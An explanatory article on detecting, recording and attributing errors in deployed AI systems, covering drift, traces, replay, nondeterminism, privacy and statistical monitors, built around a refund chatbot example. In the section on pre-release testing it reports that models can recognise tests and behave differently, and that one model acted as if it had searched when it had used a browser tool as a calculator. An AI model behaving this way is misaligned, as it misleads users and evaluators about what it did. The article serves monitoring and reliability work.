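# Tracking and attributing errors in deployed AI systems

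## What an error in a deployed AI system is, and what it takes to trace one

Tracking errors in a deployed AI system means noticing the mistakes it makes in real use, confirming that they are mistakes, and finding their causes. This applies to predictive models, such as those that score loan applications, to chatbots, and to AI agents, which carry out tasks by operating other software. A *deployed AI system* is a model together with everything that serves it to real users: the instructions that accompany each request, the documents it can search, the tools it can use, and the software and hardware that run it. The *developer* builds the model or system, and the *deployer*, often a different company, puts it to use.

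Suppose an online shop gives refunds for 30 days after purchase, but its support chatbot tells a customer, "You can return this item for a refund within 60 days." The customer has no reason to doubt the answer, so someone at the shop has to discover that it is wrong and then work out why the system produced it.

British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, decided a real dispute of this kind in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). Jake Moffatt had asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares after a death in the family. The chatbot replied that travellers could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already flown, but it linked to a page on the airline's website that ruled out applications after travel. The tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay Moffatt $812.02.

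### Basic terms

An *error* is an output or action that falls short of a stated standard of correct behaviour. The choice of standard matters because the chatbot's sentence fails against the shop's refund policy but would pass a test of tone. Reliability engineers have older terms that make finer distinctions. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a "failure" as the moment when a service departs from correct service, an "error" as the bad internal state that leads to the failure, and a "fault" as the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of the error. People who work on AI commonly use "error" for the visible mistake, but the definition of a fault also suits AI systems, because investigators have to infer the cause and may get it wrong.

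An *incident* is an event, or a group of related errors, serious enough for someone to investigate or report. Official definitions can be narrower. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025), a paper for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), defines an AI incident as an event that leads to harm, such as injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violation of human rights or damage to property. An event that could plausibly lead to such harm is an AI hazard. A wrong refund period that a clerk corrects the same afternoon is an error but not an incident under the OECD's definition.

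*Ground truth* is the correct answer or real outcome used to judge an output, in this case the refund period that applied to that customer on that day. A *label* is a recorded judgement of ground truth for one case, which can come from a person, a later outcome or another model. A *baseline* is the earlier performance or data that a developer compares with current behaviour. If the shop does not know how often its chatbot misquoted the period last month, it cannot tell whether this month's twelve complaints reflect an increase in errors.

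Two kinds of change in the world can turn a good system into a bad one. Let X be the system's inputs and y the correct answer. *Data drift* is a change in P(X), the frequency of each kind of input. *Concept drift* is a change in P(y|X), the probability of each correct answer given the input. *Time to Retrain* (2024) defines the terms this way because the literature had used them interchangeably. In January the chatbot receives many more questions about unwanted gifts, which is data drift. When the shop shortens its refund period from 60 days to 30, customers keep asking the same question but the right answer changes, which is concept drift. *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020) uses the term more broadly, for any change in the joint distribution P(X, y), which equals P(X) multiplied by P(y|X), so the January rush alone would qualify. The narrow sense is more useful to an investigator because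 a developer can measure a change in inputs from the inputs alone, but needs fresh labels to detect a change in the right answers.

A *regression* is a worsening of behaviour after a change to the system, and a better average can hide one. Suppose an old model answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly and its replacement answers 850. The replacement may have gained 110 questions and lost 60. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) calls each such loss a "negative flip" and defines the negative flip rate as the share of the old model's correct answers that were lost, here 60/800, or 7.5%. Measured losses can be much larger. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) examined language models that judge whether a document is relevant to a search query. Under one prompt, moving from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini lost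 28.0% of the earlier correct judgements, while moving from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 lost 6.7%. A second prompt produced higher losses for nearly all the model families, so the loss depended on the combination of model and prompt.

*Attribution* is finding which component, change, data or step caused an error. It is a separate task from detection, and usually a harder one.

### Where the fault can lie

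The model computes each answer using its *weights*, which are numbers set during *training*. The *prompt* is text that the deployer places before each conversation ("You are a support assistant for..."). Many chatbots also search a store of company documents and add the passages they find to the request. *Tools* are outside programs that the model can call, for instance to look up an order. The *harness* is the software that manages prompts, memory and tools. Serving software distributes requests among machines, and hardware does the arithmetic. The user is also part of the system, because their message is part of the input.

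A fault in almost any of these layers can produce the same sentence about 60 days:

| Cause | How it leads to "60 days" | Evidence that would single it out |
|---|---|---|
| Outdated document | The document store still contains last year's policy | The recorded request includes the old page; with the new page in its place, the answer becomes 30 days |
| Failed retrieval | The search returns nothing, or a page for business customers, and the model fills the gap | The current policy is in the store but missing from the recorded request; adding it by hand gives 30 days |
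| Changed prompt | Someone added a holiday offer to the instructions and nobody took it out | Wrong answers start at the time of the edit; the earlier prompt ends them |
| Tool fault | The order lookup returns the wrong product category | The tool's recorded reply disagrees with the order database |
| Lost message | The harness drops the message in which the customer named the item | The text that the customer typed differs from the text that reached the model |
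| Serving fault | Defective software or hardware corrupts the computation, although the input is right | Wrong answers cluster on certain machines or at certain hours; the same request succeeds elsewhere |
| Habit learned in training | The model saw many 60-day policies and repeats one despite the page in front of it | The error survives the right page, the old prompt and a sound machine; a differently trained model avoids it |
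| User's message | The customer pasted in an old email that promised 60 days | The figure is in the customer's own text; without it the answer is 30 days |

The wrong output alone does not reveal its cause. Nearly every test in the table needs a record of what the model received, and several require running the request again with one element changed. In the Air Canada case, the airline gave the tribunal no information about the nature of its chatbot, and the decision names no technical cause. Either an outdated document or a pattern learned in training would explain the chatbot's answer.

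An error can also result from a combination of causes. If the search returns nothing and the model then guesses 60 days, the shop can prevent the error by repairing the search or by instructing the model to refer such questions to a person. Either repair is enough, so choosing which failure to call the cause partly means deciding who should fix the error.

Errors in deployed AI systems often come from outside the model, though people tend to suspect the model first. *Failure Modes in LLM Systems* (2025) sorts fifteen ways in which applications built on large language models (LLMs) fail into three groups: reasoning, input and context, and system and operations. Only the first group lies inside the model. *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* (2026) counts failures reported by users of open-source models. Of 239 cases of incorrect functionality, 139 came from the software environment, the hardware,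 or the user's own configuration and usage. People who install a model themselves have more chances to misconfigure it than customers of a finished chatbot, so the proportion will not carry over to commercial services, but blaming the model by default is probably a mistake there too.

### How these errors differ from ordinary software bugs

Programmers usually start debugging conventional software by reproducing the bug. Language models can give different answers to identical input, so a correct answer on a second attempt doesn't show that the problem is gone. This variation also complicates the usual practice of rerunning a fixed set of tests after every change and counting any failure as a regression. *CASPER* (2026) takes up an earlier argument by Ma and colleagues that developers of LLM systems should judge regressions by "slices", groups of related cases on which the model should do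 uniformly well or uniformly badly. Results on a single case are too noisy to judge by, and an average over all cases would hide the problem. For the shop, one slice might contain every question about returning sale items.

Conventional software also tends to crash or return an error code when it fails, whereas an answer with the wrong refund period produces the same technical signals as a correct one. Pandey and Singh (2026), in *FailureAtlas*, describe such a silent failure in a gateway, the software that passes requests between an application and several model providers. Two processes serving the same conversation each read its history, added a turn and wrote the history back. The second overwrote the first one's addition, so turns of the conversation were lost. Every request still returned HTTP 200, the web's code for success, and response times and error rates looked normal. Pandey and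 Singh noticed only because a separate test of conversational consistency gave unexpectedly low scores. They conclude that the most severe failures in this layer are silent. That is plausible, but only two of the five failures in their catalogue are silent, and they work for a gateway company. They also left the category of model behaviour empty because they had no cases they could document and reproduce.

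It can also be unclear what counts as correct. The shop's policy page may give 30 days while a promotional email gives 60, and the law may give the customer rights that neither mentions. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority uses refunds as a worked example in *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026). A business has to design its refund agent around statutory rights, which differ for faulty goods and for a change of mind, and around its own contract terms, such as an extended returns period. An agent that overlooks the extended period is in error even if its answer matches the statute. A chatbot that accurately repeats the shop's policy can also fail if that policy is unlawful. This fits the account given by Avižienis and colleagues, in which a service can fail because its specification was inadequate.

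### Why testing before release is not enough

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), a study from OpenAI, describes three limits of the tests that developers run before releasing a system. The test questions may not cover the uses that cause trouble. Testers often choose questions because they are hard or adversarial, so the failure rate on them doesn't estimate the rate in ordinary use. Models can also sometimes tell that they are being tested and behave differently. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts, it labelled as tests at least 98.9% of those from each conventional test suite and 5.38% of those from real conversations.

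Their remedy was to take real conversations from an earlier deployment, cut each off after a user's message, and let the unreleased model write the next reply. When a misbehaviour's frequency later changed by a factor of at least 1.5, this method predicted the direction of change correctly in 92% of comparable cases, compared with 54% for a set of deliberately challenging prompts. It still made large errors. GPT-5.4 sometimes used a browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The method forecast 1.7 such cases per 100,000 conversations, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher, mostly because the simulated environment did not match the real one. Only measurement after release could reveal the gap. The method also depends on records from a previous deployment, so it can supplement tracking but not replace it.

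Even well-designed tests can miss rare failures. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. If conversations are independent, the chance of seeing it in a simulation of 1 million is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁷)^1,000,000, or about 9.5%. A service that handles a billion conversations would have about a hundred such failures on average. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) extrapolates from a small test to as many as a thousand times more queries. This helps, but the developer has to choose in advance which behaviour to forecast.

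The system and its surroundings also keep changing after the tests end. Williams and colleagues found that the frequency of many kinds of misbehaviour varied more within the life of one model than between that model and its successor, although updates to the prompt may explain part of this. A provider can update a model without warning the businesses that build on it, and *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) describes such regressions going undetected until users complain. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes repeating a fixed set of tests after any change of model version, prompt template or search ranking, and after major updates to the documents. The shop should run such tests, which would catch a bad edit to the prompt but miss a change in refund policy that nobody had entered in the test answers.

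### The state of the practice

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) gives the broadest account of how organisations do this work. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published it in March 2026 as NIST AI 800-4. The report draws on 87 papers and on three workshops held in April and May 2025 with about 200 outside experts, as well as staff from federal agencies. Two reviewers sorted the participants' statements by theme, and the team applied the same themes to excerpts from the papers.

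The result is a scheme of six kinds of monitoring. Functionality monitoring checks whether the system still works as intended, and operational monitoring checks whether its infrastructure provides a consistent service. Human factors monitoring covers the system's quality and transparency for its users. Security monitoring looks for vulnerability to attack and misuse, compliance monitoring looks for breaches of law and regulation, and large-scale impacts monitoring looks for widespread downstream effects. The wrong refund period is first a functionality problem, and also a compliance problem if the shop acts on it.

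The report's main finding is that best practices, validated methods and even common terminology for monitoring are still at an early stage. Participants lacked agreed baselines, reliable ways to detect drift and good ground truth, and they had trouble assembling logs from systems spread over many machines. One asked, "If harm arises, is there some way to backtrack?" These findings reflect what practitioners felt they were missing in mid-2025, when the literature search closed. Rao and colleagues did not test any monitoring methods, so their report does not show which ones work.

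Tracing an error takes six steps: record, detect, label, attribute, correct and report. In the Air Canada case, the record before the tribunal was a screenshot that the customer, Moffatt, had kept. Moffatt detected the error after employees explained that the airline did not allow retroactive applications. In February 2023, nearly three months after the conversation, a representative labeled the error by conceding that the chatbot had used "misleading words". The decision does not mention anyone at the airline attributing the error to a cause. For correction, the representative wrote that the airline had noted the issue so that it could update the chatbot. The tribunal publicly reported the error in its judgment a year later.

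## Recording what the system did

When the shop learns that its chatbot promised a customer 60 days, it needs to know what input the model had received when it made the promise. A *trace*, the ordered record of every step a system took to answer one request, can show this. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) recommends that developers use traces to test and debug agents, because many failures do not show in the final answer.

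### How a trace is built

The system gives each request an identifier on arrival, and every component that works on the request copies the identifier into its own records. Each step gets a separate record, called a *span*, with a pointer to the step that started it. Software can then assemble the spans into a tree. A useful span holds the step's input, output, start time and duration, and the version and settings of the component that performed it.

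Suppose the shop cut its refund period from 60 days to 30 on 1 January. On 14 January a customer asks about a lamp bought on 2 December, 43 days earlier. A short trace of request r-4821 might look like this:

| Step | Input | Output | Start, duration | Versions and settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Whole request | "I bought a lamp on 2 December. Can I still return it?" | "You can return this item for a refund within 60 days." | 10:32:07.0, 3.3 s | Harness 5.2 |
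| 1.1 Order lookup | Customer 7719 | Lamp, household goods, 2 December | 10:32:07.1, 0.2 s | Order tool 3.0 |
| 1.2 Document search | "refund period household goods" | Page "returns-policy", with its full text | 10:32:07.4, 0.3 s | Page version: March 2025 |
| 1.3 Model call | Prompt, customer's message, order record, policy page | "You can return this item for a refund within 60 days." | 10:32:07.7, 2.5 s | Model requested and model that answered; prompt 14; temperature 0.7; server 3 |

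The document search is the main suspect, because it returned the March 2025 policy page, which still promises 60 days. The trace doesn't prove that the page caused the answer, since the model might have written "60 days" with the new page too. But without the right fields the shop could not even get this far:

| Missing from the trace | What the shop could no longer establish |
|---|---|
| Version and text of the retrieved page | Whether the model read last year's policy or this year's, as both pages have the same name |
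| Search query and results | Whether the search missed the current policy |
| Prompt text and version | Whether someone had left a holiday offer in the instructions |
| Order tool's reply | Whether the lookup returned the wrong product category |
| Customer's message as typed, kept apart from the model's input | Whether the harness dropped part of the message, or the customer supplied the figure of 60 days |
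| Server and serving software | Whether wrong answers cluster on a faulty machine |
| Version of the model that answered | Whether the error is a habit of one model that another lacks |

A version number helps only while the old version still exists. If the shop overwrites its policy page, nobody can look up the "March 2025" text. A saved hash, a short code computed from the text, would show whether two pages were identical but could not recover the lost page.

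### OpenTelemetry's conventions

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that sets common formats for traces and other operating data. Its conventions for generative AI give standard names to steps and fields. In an example from OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call*, one question to a coding assistant produces a top-level step called `invoke_agent`, with a `chat` step beneath it for each model call and an `execute_tool` step for each tool call.

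OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* gives each field a requirement level. Software must record the type of operation, the provider, the name of the requested model if available, and the random seed if the request includes one. Recording the name of the model that answered is only recommended. All content is opt-in, including the prompt, the messages, the search query, the retrieved documents, and each tool's input and reply. With the default settings, the shop would keep the model names, timings and token counts of request r-4821 (a token is a word or part of a word). It might notice a change of model, but it could not tell whether the error came from an outdated policy page or an edited prompt.

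Even after opting in, the shop may not record which version of a document or prompt the system used. Under the conventions, the record of each retrieved document needs only an identifier and a relevance score, so it could read "returns-policy, 0.91" whichever year's page the search found. The fields for a model call include the prompt's text but not its version number. The shop can add its own version fields, and if it saves the model's full input, it can recover the policy page from that.

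The conventions are also still changing. Greptime (2026), a database company, reports that version 1.37 renamed the provider field and version 1.40 added the retrieval step. In June 2026 the project moved the conventions into their own repository. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reports that the new repository still had "Development" status and no official release as of 21 August. OpenTelemetry told the makers of older recording software to keep the old field names as the default, to avoid breaking existing set-ups. One tool may therefore store the provider as `gen_ai.system` and another as `gen_ai.provider.name`, and a search for one name will miss records stored under the other. The shop should use the conventions and note in each trace which version it followed.

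### Replay

*Replaying* a request means running it again from the trace, either as recorded or with one change, such as replacing the old policy page with the current one.

*Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) presents a tool that saves the input and output of every model call, tool call and routing decision, along with details such as the model version. When replaying a run, the developer can have each step return its saved output or run again. If every step returns its saved output, the replay repeats the run exactly without calling the model, but it cannot test a repair because the repaired code never runs. To test a repair, the developer runs some steps live. In one of the paper's six test incidents, an agent had issued a refund whose amount came from the order number. During the replay, the repaired refund tool received the saved request and blocked the payment.

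The tool gave the expected verdict on both the faulty and the repaired code in all six incidents. However, Chawla and Koul wrote the incidents, repairs and checks together, and simulated the model. Their test shows that the mechanism works, but not how many real incidents it could reproduce.

The replay system in *Repair or Resample?* (2026), designed for groups of cooperating agents, also saves how the steps depended on one another and the starting configuration. Even with all of this saved, a live model call may not give the same answer twice.

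### Why the same request can give a different answer

Outputs vary between runs partly by design, because a language model computes a probability for every possible next token and the software draws one at random. The *temperature* setting controls how strongly the draw favours likely tokens, and at zero the software always takes the most likely one. A *seed* fixes the random numbers used in the draw. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out that a seed controls only this source of variation, not numerical differences. Some providers also withhold these controls, and according to *Causal Agent Replay* (2026), current leading models may not accept a temperature setting.

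Numerical differences arise because computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions matters. In ordinary computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A server processes requests from several customers together in a *batch*, and the batch's size affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Other customers' requests can therefore change the shop's result very slightly. If two tokens are almost tied, that small change can alter which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer then continues from a different token.

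Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) measured the effect. The researchers sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to the open model Qwen3-235B at temperature zero. They received 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. They then split, with 992 giving Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". After the researchers replaced the arithmetic routines with *batch-invariant* ones, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. The figure of 80 comes from one prompt and one model, so other services may vary more or less.

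Using batch-invariant software to make answers repeatable slows the service down. In a speed test on a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the standard software and 42 seconds with the faster of two batch-invariant versions. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a worse case, in which a single request that needed a repeatable answer forced ten others through the slower routines and cut the server's total output by 56%. A company that rents its model usually can't choose how the provider batches requests.

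Later work found that the same request can produce different outputs even when a server handles requests one at a time. To save work, servers keep intermediate results for text they have already processed, such as a prompt that opens every conversation. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) compared runs that reused these results with runs that recomputed everything, using a temperature of zero and a fixed seed, on 80 tasks in which a model used tools over several turns. Repeated runs without reuse matched in every token. Switching between the two modes changed the course the small model Qwen2.5-7B took in 37.4% of tasks when its weights were stored at 16-bit precision, and in 82.5% when they were compressed to four bits. These rates are for one program, llama.cpp. In a separate test on school mathematics, reuse changed which questions the model got right but had no detectable effect on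 its overall accuracy.

When the researchers restored the stored results to the same state, each mode gave exactly the same output again. The server was predictable, but its answer depended on the stored results as well as the request. OpenTelemetry's conventions include a count of the input tokens that came from a cache. The shop can use that count to tell that the server reused stored results, but it cannot recreate them from the count.

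The numerical effects still matter at higher temperatures. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that they noticeably shift token probabilities that lie between about 0.2 and 0.8, but barely change those near 0 or 1.

For these reasons the shop should compare error rates instead of single answers. Suppose the chatbot wrongly says "60 days" in 30% of runs with the old policy page. One correct answer with the new page is weak evidence that the change helped, because the shop would see it 70% of the time even if the page made no difference. Ten correct answers in a row would happen by luck only about 2.8% of the time (0.7¹⁰). *Causal Agent Replay* also measures how often an unaltered replay takes the same actions as the original, which gives investigators a baseline for judging the effect of any change they make.

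### When the surroundings have changed

A tool may return a different result in a rerun because a web page or database has changed since the original run. Using the reply saved in the trace avoids this problem until the altered run sends the tool a new request, for which the trace has no reply.

A replay can differ from the original run even when it uses recorded code instead of a live model. In *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, Liu and Lu (2026) re-executed the recorded code from 71 failed agent runs in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. Under the declared settings, 42 replays matched the original runs in printed output, database changes and test results. When they also reset the random-number generator before every interaction, 68 matched.

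Most of the 29 mismatches under the declared settings were harmless. In 25 of them, the first difference was the printed expiry time of a login, and 24 of those 25 runs still ended with the right database and test result. The other four mismatched runs printed the right text but left different data behind. If Liu and Lu had ignored the printed text, they would have counted 66 of the 71 runs as reproduced, or 93% instead of 59%. Anyone who reports reproducing a failure therefore needs to specify what they compared.

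Two replays can also pass every check and still differ in a hidden way. One of the runs contained 20 logins, and its reconstructions under both settings matched the original on every check. Liu and Lu then ran a program on each reconstruction that logged out of the current session and tried to use the credential from the first login. The credential worked in only one reconstruction. In the other, the repeated resets had made the first and latest logins produce identical credentials, so logging out cancelled both. The original run's log also contains only one distinct credential, so the reconstruction in which the credential still worked was the less faithful one. A correction tested there could succeed even though it would have failed in the original run.

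### Scattered and incomplete logs

The shop may run the harness itself, rent the model from one company and buy document search from another. Each supplier keeps its own log, and the logs can be matched only if the request identifier is passed along with the request. OpenTelemetry warns that even the recorded provider may be wrong, because some companies pass requests on to other companies' models through an interface that looks like OpenAI's. The shop should save the identifier that the provider attaches to each response so that the provider can find its own record, though it may still decline to share it. Rao and colleagues list a lack of information sharing about data, model components and incidents among the problems that affect every kind of monitoring.

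Products also differ in what they export. According to *Inside the LLM Call*, the coding assistant VS Code Copilot emits full traces. OpenAI's Codex exports event logs and metrics, and Claude Code does the same but offers traces only as a trial feature. A company that used all three could not follow requests the same way in each. Missing records are also ambiguous, because an empty dashboard can mean either that nothing happened or that the system stopped reporting (OpenTelemetry, 2026).

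Full traces take up a lot of space. Huo and colleagues describe agent runs of more than 100,000 tokens, and business agents that make hundreds of calls for one loan application. Agents commonly resend the whole conversation at every step, which multiplies the volume. If each of 40 steps adds 2,500 tokens, the final conversation has 100,000 tokens, but the 40 model calls together receive 2,500 × (1 + 2 + … + 40), or 2.05 million tokens. At roughly four bytes per token, that is about 8 megabytes for one run.

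Storing each message once and rebuilding the inputs later would reduce storage to 0.4 megabytes. But the rebuilt inputs would include any messages that the harness dropped before they reached the model, which would hide that fault. Saving a hash of each input the model actually received would expose the difference and take almost no space.

Many companies keep only a sample of their traces. If the shop keeps one in 100 at random and ten customers receive the wrong refund period, the chance that it has none of those ten traces is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. The problem is worse when suppliers sample independently. If three of them each keep a tenth of their records, only one request in 1,000 leaves a complete trace. All three can keep the same requests by basing the choice on the shared request identifier. The shop could also decide after each request has finished, and keep every trace in which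 a customer complained or the chatbot mentioned a refund. It would still lose traces of errors in categories nobody thought to list.

### Privacy

The log fields that best explain an error are often the ones that reveal the most about a customer. For example, Moffatt's conversation with Air Canada's chatbot concerned a death in the family. OpenTelemetry leaves message content out by default, partly to protect privacy, although some laws require companies to keep logs.

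For systems in use, OpenTelemetry recommends storing sensitive content separately and putting only a reference to it in the trace. Operations staff can then see timings and versions, while a smaller group has access to the conversations. OpenTelemetry has not yet standardized the format of those references, and access controls can slow an investigation, as they did when Anthropic investigated its 2025 serving faults. Another option is to redact sensitive content before saving anything, as Chawla and Koul's tool does. Careless redaction can destroy evidence. If the software removed all dates from request r-4821, nobody could tell that the customer had bought the lamp 43 days earlier.

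Anthropic's Clio, which the company described in 2024, lets staff study large numbers of conversations without reading them. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) explains how it works. A language model first extracts a short description of each conversation, such as what the user wanted. A second model turns each description into a list of numbers, so that software can group descriptions with similar meanings. Clio discards small groups, such as those with fewer than 50 conversations. A third model summarises each remaining group, and a fourth grades the summary for privacy on a scale from 1 (contains direct identifiers such as names) to 5 (contains only general details).

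The descriptions omit most of what an investigator needs. *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?* (2025) reproduces Clio's first-stage instruction, which is to state the user's overall request in at most two sentences, without personal details or proper nouns. For request r-4821, the result might be "The user asked whether they could still return a household item." The chatbot's answer is missing because the instruction covers only the request. Clio can also answer other questions about the same conversations, and "Which refund period did the assistant give?" would reveal the 60-day answers. But the shop would first have to suspect a problem with the refund period, and the summaries would still not show which policy page the model had read. If only twelve customers had complained, their group could be too small for Clio to keep.

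Later work has mostly tried to make such summaries safer. *CLIOPATRA* presents an attack that extracts private information from Clio's output, and *CanaryBench* (2026) is a stress test for such leaks. *Urania* (2025) follows Clio's general approach but adds *differential privacy*, a mathematical limit on how much any one record can affect the published result. Let D and D′ be two collections that differ in one record. A method M satisfies the standard definition if, for every set S of possible results, P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ. With ε = 1 and a negligible δ, adding or removing a record can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most about 2.7.

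This is a stronger protection than a model's judgement that a summary looks safe, but it limits the influence of any single conversation, which makes the summaries less useful for tracing an individual error. *Urania* produces about 4,000 summaries and sorts them under some 70 headings. These could help a company see what people use its chatbot for, but someone has to open the original trace to explain one wrong refund period.

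A customer who complains can give permission for that, provided the shop still has the trace. Air Canada conceded its chatbot's mistake nearly three months after the conversation, when a log kept for 30 days would already have been deleted. The shop's chatbot promised 60 days to request a refund, so a customer may not discover the error until almost two months later. The shop should therefore keep its refund conversations for longer than 60 days.

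## Noticing that something has gone wrong

The trace of request r-4821 helps nobody until someone has a reason to open it. A shop with thousands of conversations a day cannot read them all, so it relies on *monitors*, programs that measure some signal and raise an alarm when it looks abnormal. Making a monitor more sensitive usually means fewer missed errors but more false alarms. Developers use six main kinds of signal:

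| Signal | Errors it can reveal | Errors it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Service metrics, such as response times and error codes | Crashes, timeouts, overloaded servers | A wrong refund period delivered promptly |
| Input drift | New kinds of question, missing or corrupted data | A change in the right answer to a familiar question |
| Output statistics | A jump in refusals, answer length or mentions of "60 days" | Rare errors, and errors already present in the baseline |
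| Fixed test questions | Wrong answers to the chosen questions, changes in the model or prompt | Errors on other questions |
| Automatic classifiers | Kinds of error that the developer has described in advance | Kinds of error nobody foresaw |
| User complaints | Unforeseen errors that cost users something | Errors that users do not notice |

### Service metrics

Operations teams track how many requests end in an error code and how long users wait for the first token. These measurements are easy to collect and need no labels. They work well for detecting the most common failures in serious incidents on model-serving platforms. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025) studied 156 such incidents on a Microsoft platform between April and June 2025 and found that nearly three-quarters produced HTTP 500, the code for an internal server error.

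Service metrics do not measure whether an answer is right. In *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production*, a review of 44 studies, Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde (2026) point out that a model's performance can decline while processor and memory use stay normal. A single request can also produce conflicting status codes. Ranganathan and colleagues describe long requests that timed out for the customer with code 408, although the backend server eventually returned the success code 200. A monitor that read only the server's code would have counted those requests as successes.

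### Testing for input drift

*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 papers, reports that ground truth is often missing while a system runs, so teams use drift as a stand-in for performance. To detect drift, a *two-sample test* compares recent inputs with a baseline and calculates how often chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed.

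The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test compares the baseline and recent distributions of one numerical feature, such as the time since a customer's purchase. Let F₀(x) be the share of baseline customers who bought their item no more than x days ago, and F₁(x) the same share for recent customers. The test statistic D is the largest gap between F₀ and F₁ at any x. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the threshold for a 5% false-alarm rate as 1.36 × √((n₀ + n₁)/(n₀n₁)), where n₀ and n₁ are the baseline and recent sample sizes.

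With 1,000 messages from November and 1,000 from January, the threshold is 0.061. If 70% of the November messages concern purchases from the last 30 days, but only 58% of the January ones do, D is at least 0.12 and the shop can conclude that its inputs have drifted.

For text or images, software can turn each input into a list of numbers and measure the distance between the two groups. A *permutation test* then pools the inputs and, perhaps 1,000 times, shuffles them into two new groups of the original sizes and measures the distance again. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a distance at least as large as the original distance, the difference counts as drift. This works with any measure of distance, but inputs with many dimensions need larger samples.

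Drift does not always increase errors. With 100,000 messages in each month, the threshold falls to 0.006, so a shift of less than one percentage point would set off the alarm. Even the larger January shift does not raise the error rate if the chatbot handles both kinds of question equally well. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) trained a network on clean images of handwritten digits, then tested it on images that were blurred, had a zigzag line across them, or had the digit moved. Moving the digit was the only change that consistently raised the error rate by more than their limit of 10 percentage points, although it is arguably the mildest of the three to a human eye.

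Concept drift, such as the shop's change of refund period, can also increase errors while the inputs stay the same. An input drift alarm is therefore a reason to check some answers, but the lack of one is weak evidence that the answers are right.

### Why daily tests raise false alarms

An ordinary test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm each time someone runs it. If the shop tests fresh data every day and nothing changes, the chance of at least one false alarm within two weeks is 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or 51%. Farran (2026) warns in *When Your Model Stops Working* that after a year a false alarm is all but certain. The shop should expect about 18 in that time.

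Adding new data to the old and testing again has the same flaw. Podkopaev and Ramdas simulated 1,000 data streams whose average never changed, and recalculated an ordinary statistical bound as the data arrived. The bound's nominal error rate was 10%, but more than 10% of the streams soon had a false alarm. A stricter threshold for each test restores the guaranteed limit on false alarms, but delays the detection of real changes.

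A *sequential test* stays valid however often someone looks at the results. The shop could use one on a random sample of answers to test the hypothesis that no more than 2% are wrong. It would start a score at 1, then multiply it by 3 for each wrong answer and by 0.959 for each right one. Each factor is the probability of that result at a feared error rate of 6% divided by its probability at the accepted rate of 2% (0.06/0.02 = 3 and 0.94/0.98 ≈ 0.959).

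If the true error rate is 2%, the average factor is 0.02 × 3 + 0.98 × 0.959, which equals 1 apart from rounding, so the score does not grow on average. By Ville's inequality, the probability that the score *ever* reaches 1/α is then at most α. For α = 5%, the shop raises the alarm at a score of 20. Five wrong answers among the first 60 would be enough, because 3⁵ × 0.959⁵⁵ is just over 24. If the true error rate is 6% from the start, the alarm takes between about 110 and 155 checked answers on average.

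The simple version reacts slowly to a late change. After 1,000 answers with a 2% error rate, the score will typically have fallen below one hundred-millionth, and it has to climb back from there before it can reach the threshold. The shop can instead start a new score at every answer and raise the alarm when any of them reaches the threshold. The guarantee is then different. With a threshold of 1,000, the average wait for a false alarm is at least 1,000 answers, a result Podkopaev and Ramdas take from earlier work. A rise in the error rate to 6% would trigger the alarm within about 300 answers on average, however long the quiet period had lasted. This version is probably more practical for a system that will run for years.

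The method that Podkopaev and Ramdas themselves propose is built to ignore harmless drift. It works as follows:

1. From a labelled baseline sample, calculate an upper limit on the model's original error rate.
2. Choose a tolerance, such as five percentage points.
3. As labels arrive for recent cases, keep updating a lower limit on the current error rate, using a formula that remains valid under continuous checking.
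4. Raise the alarm when the lower limit exceeds the upper limit plus the tolerance.

The chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below a level chosen in advance, even if the inputs keep changing. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) uses the same running measure of risk. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) addresses the case where no labels arrive, so errors must be estimated from unlabelled data.

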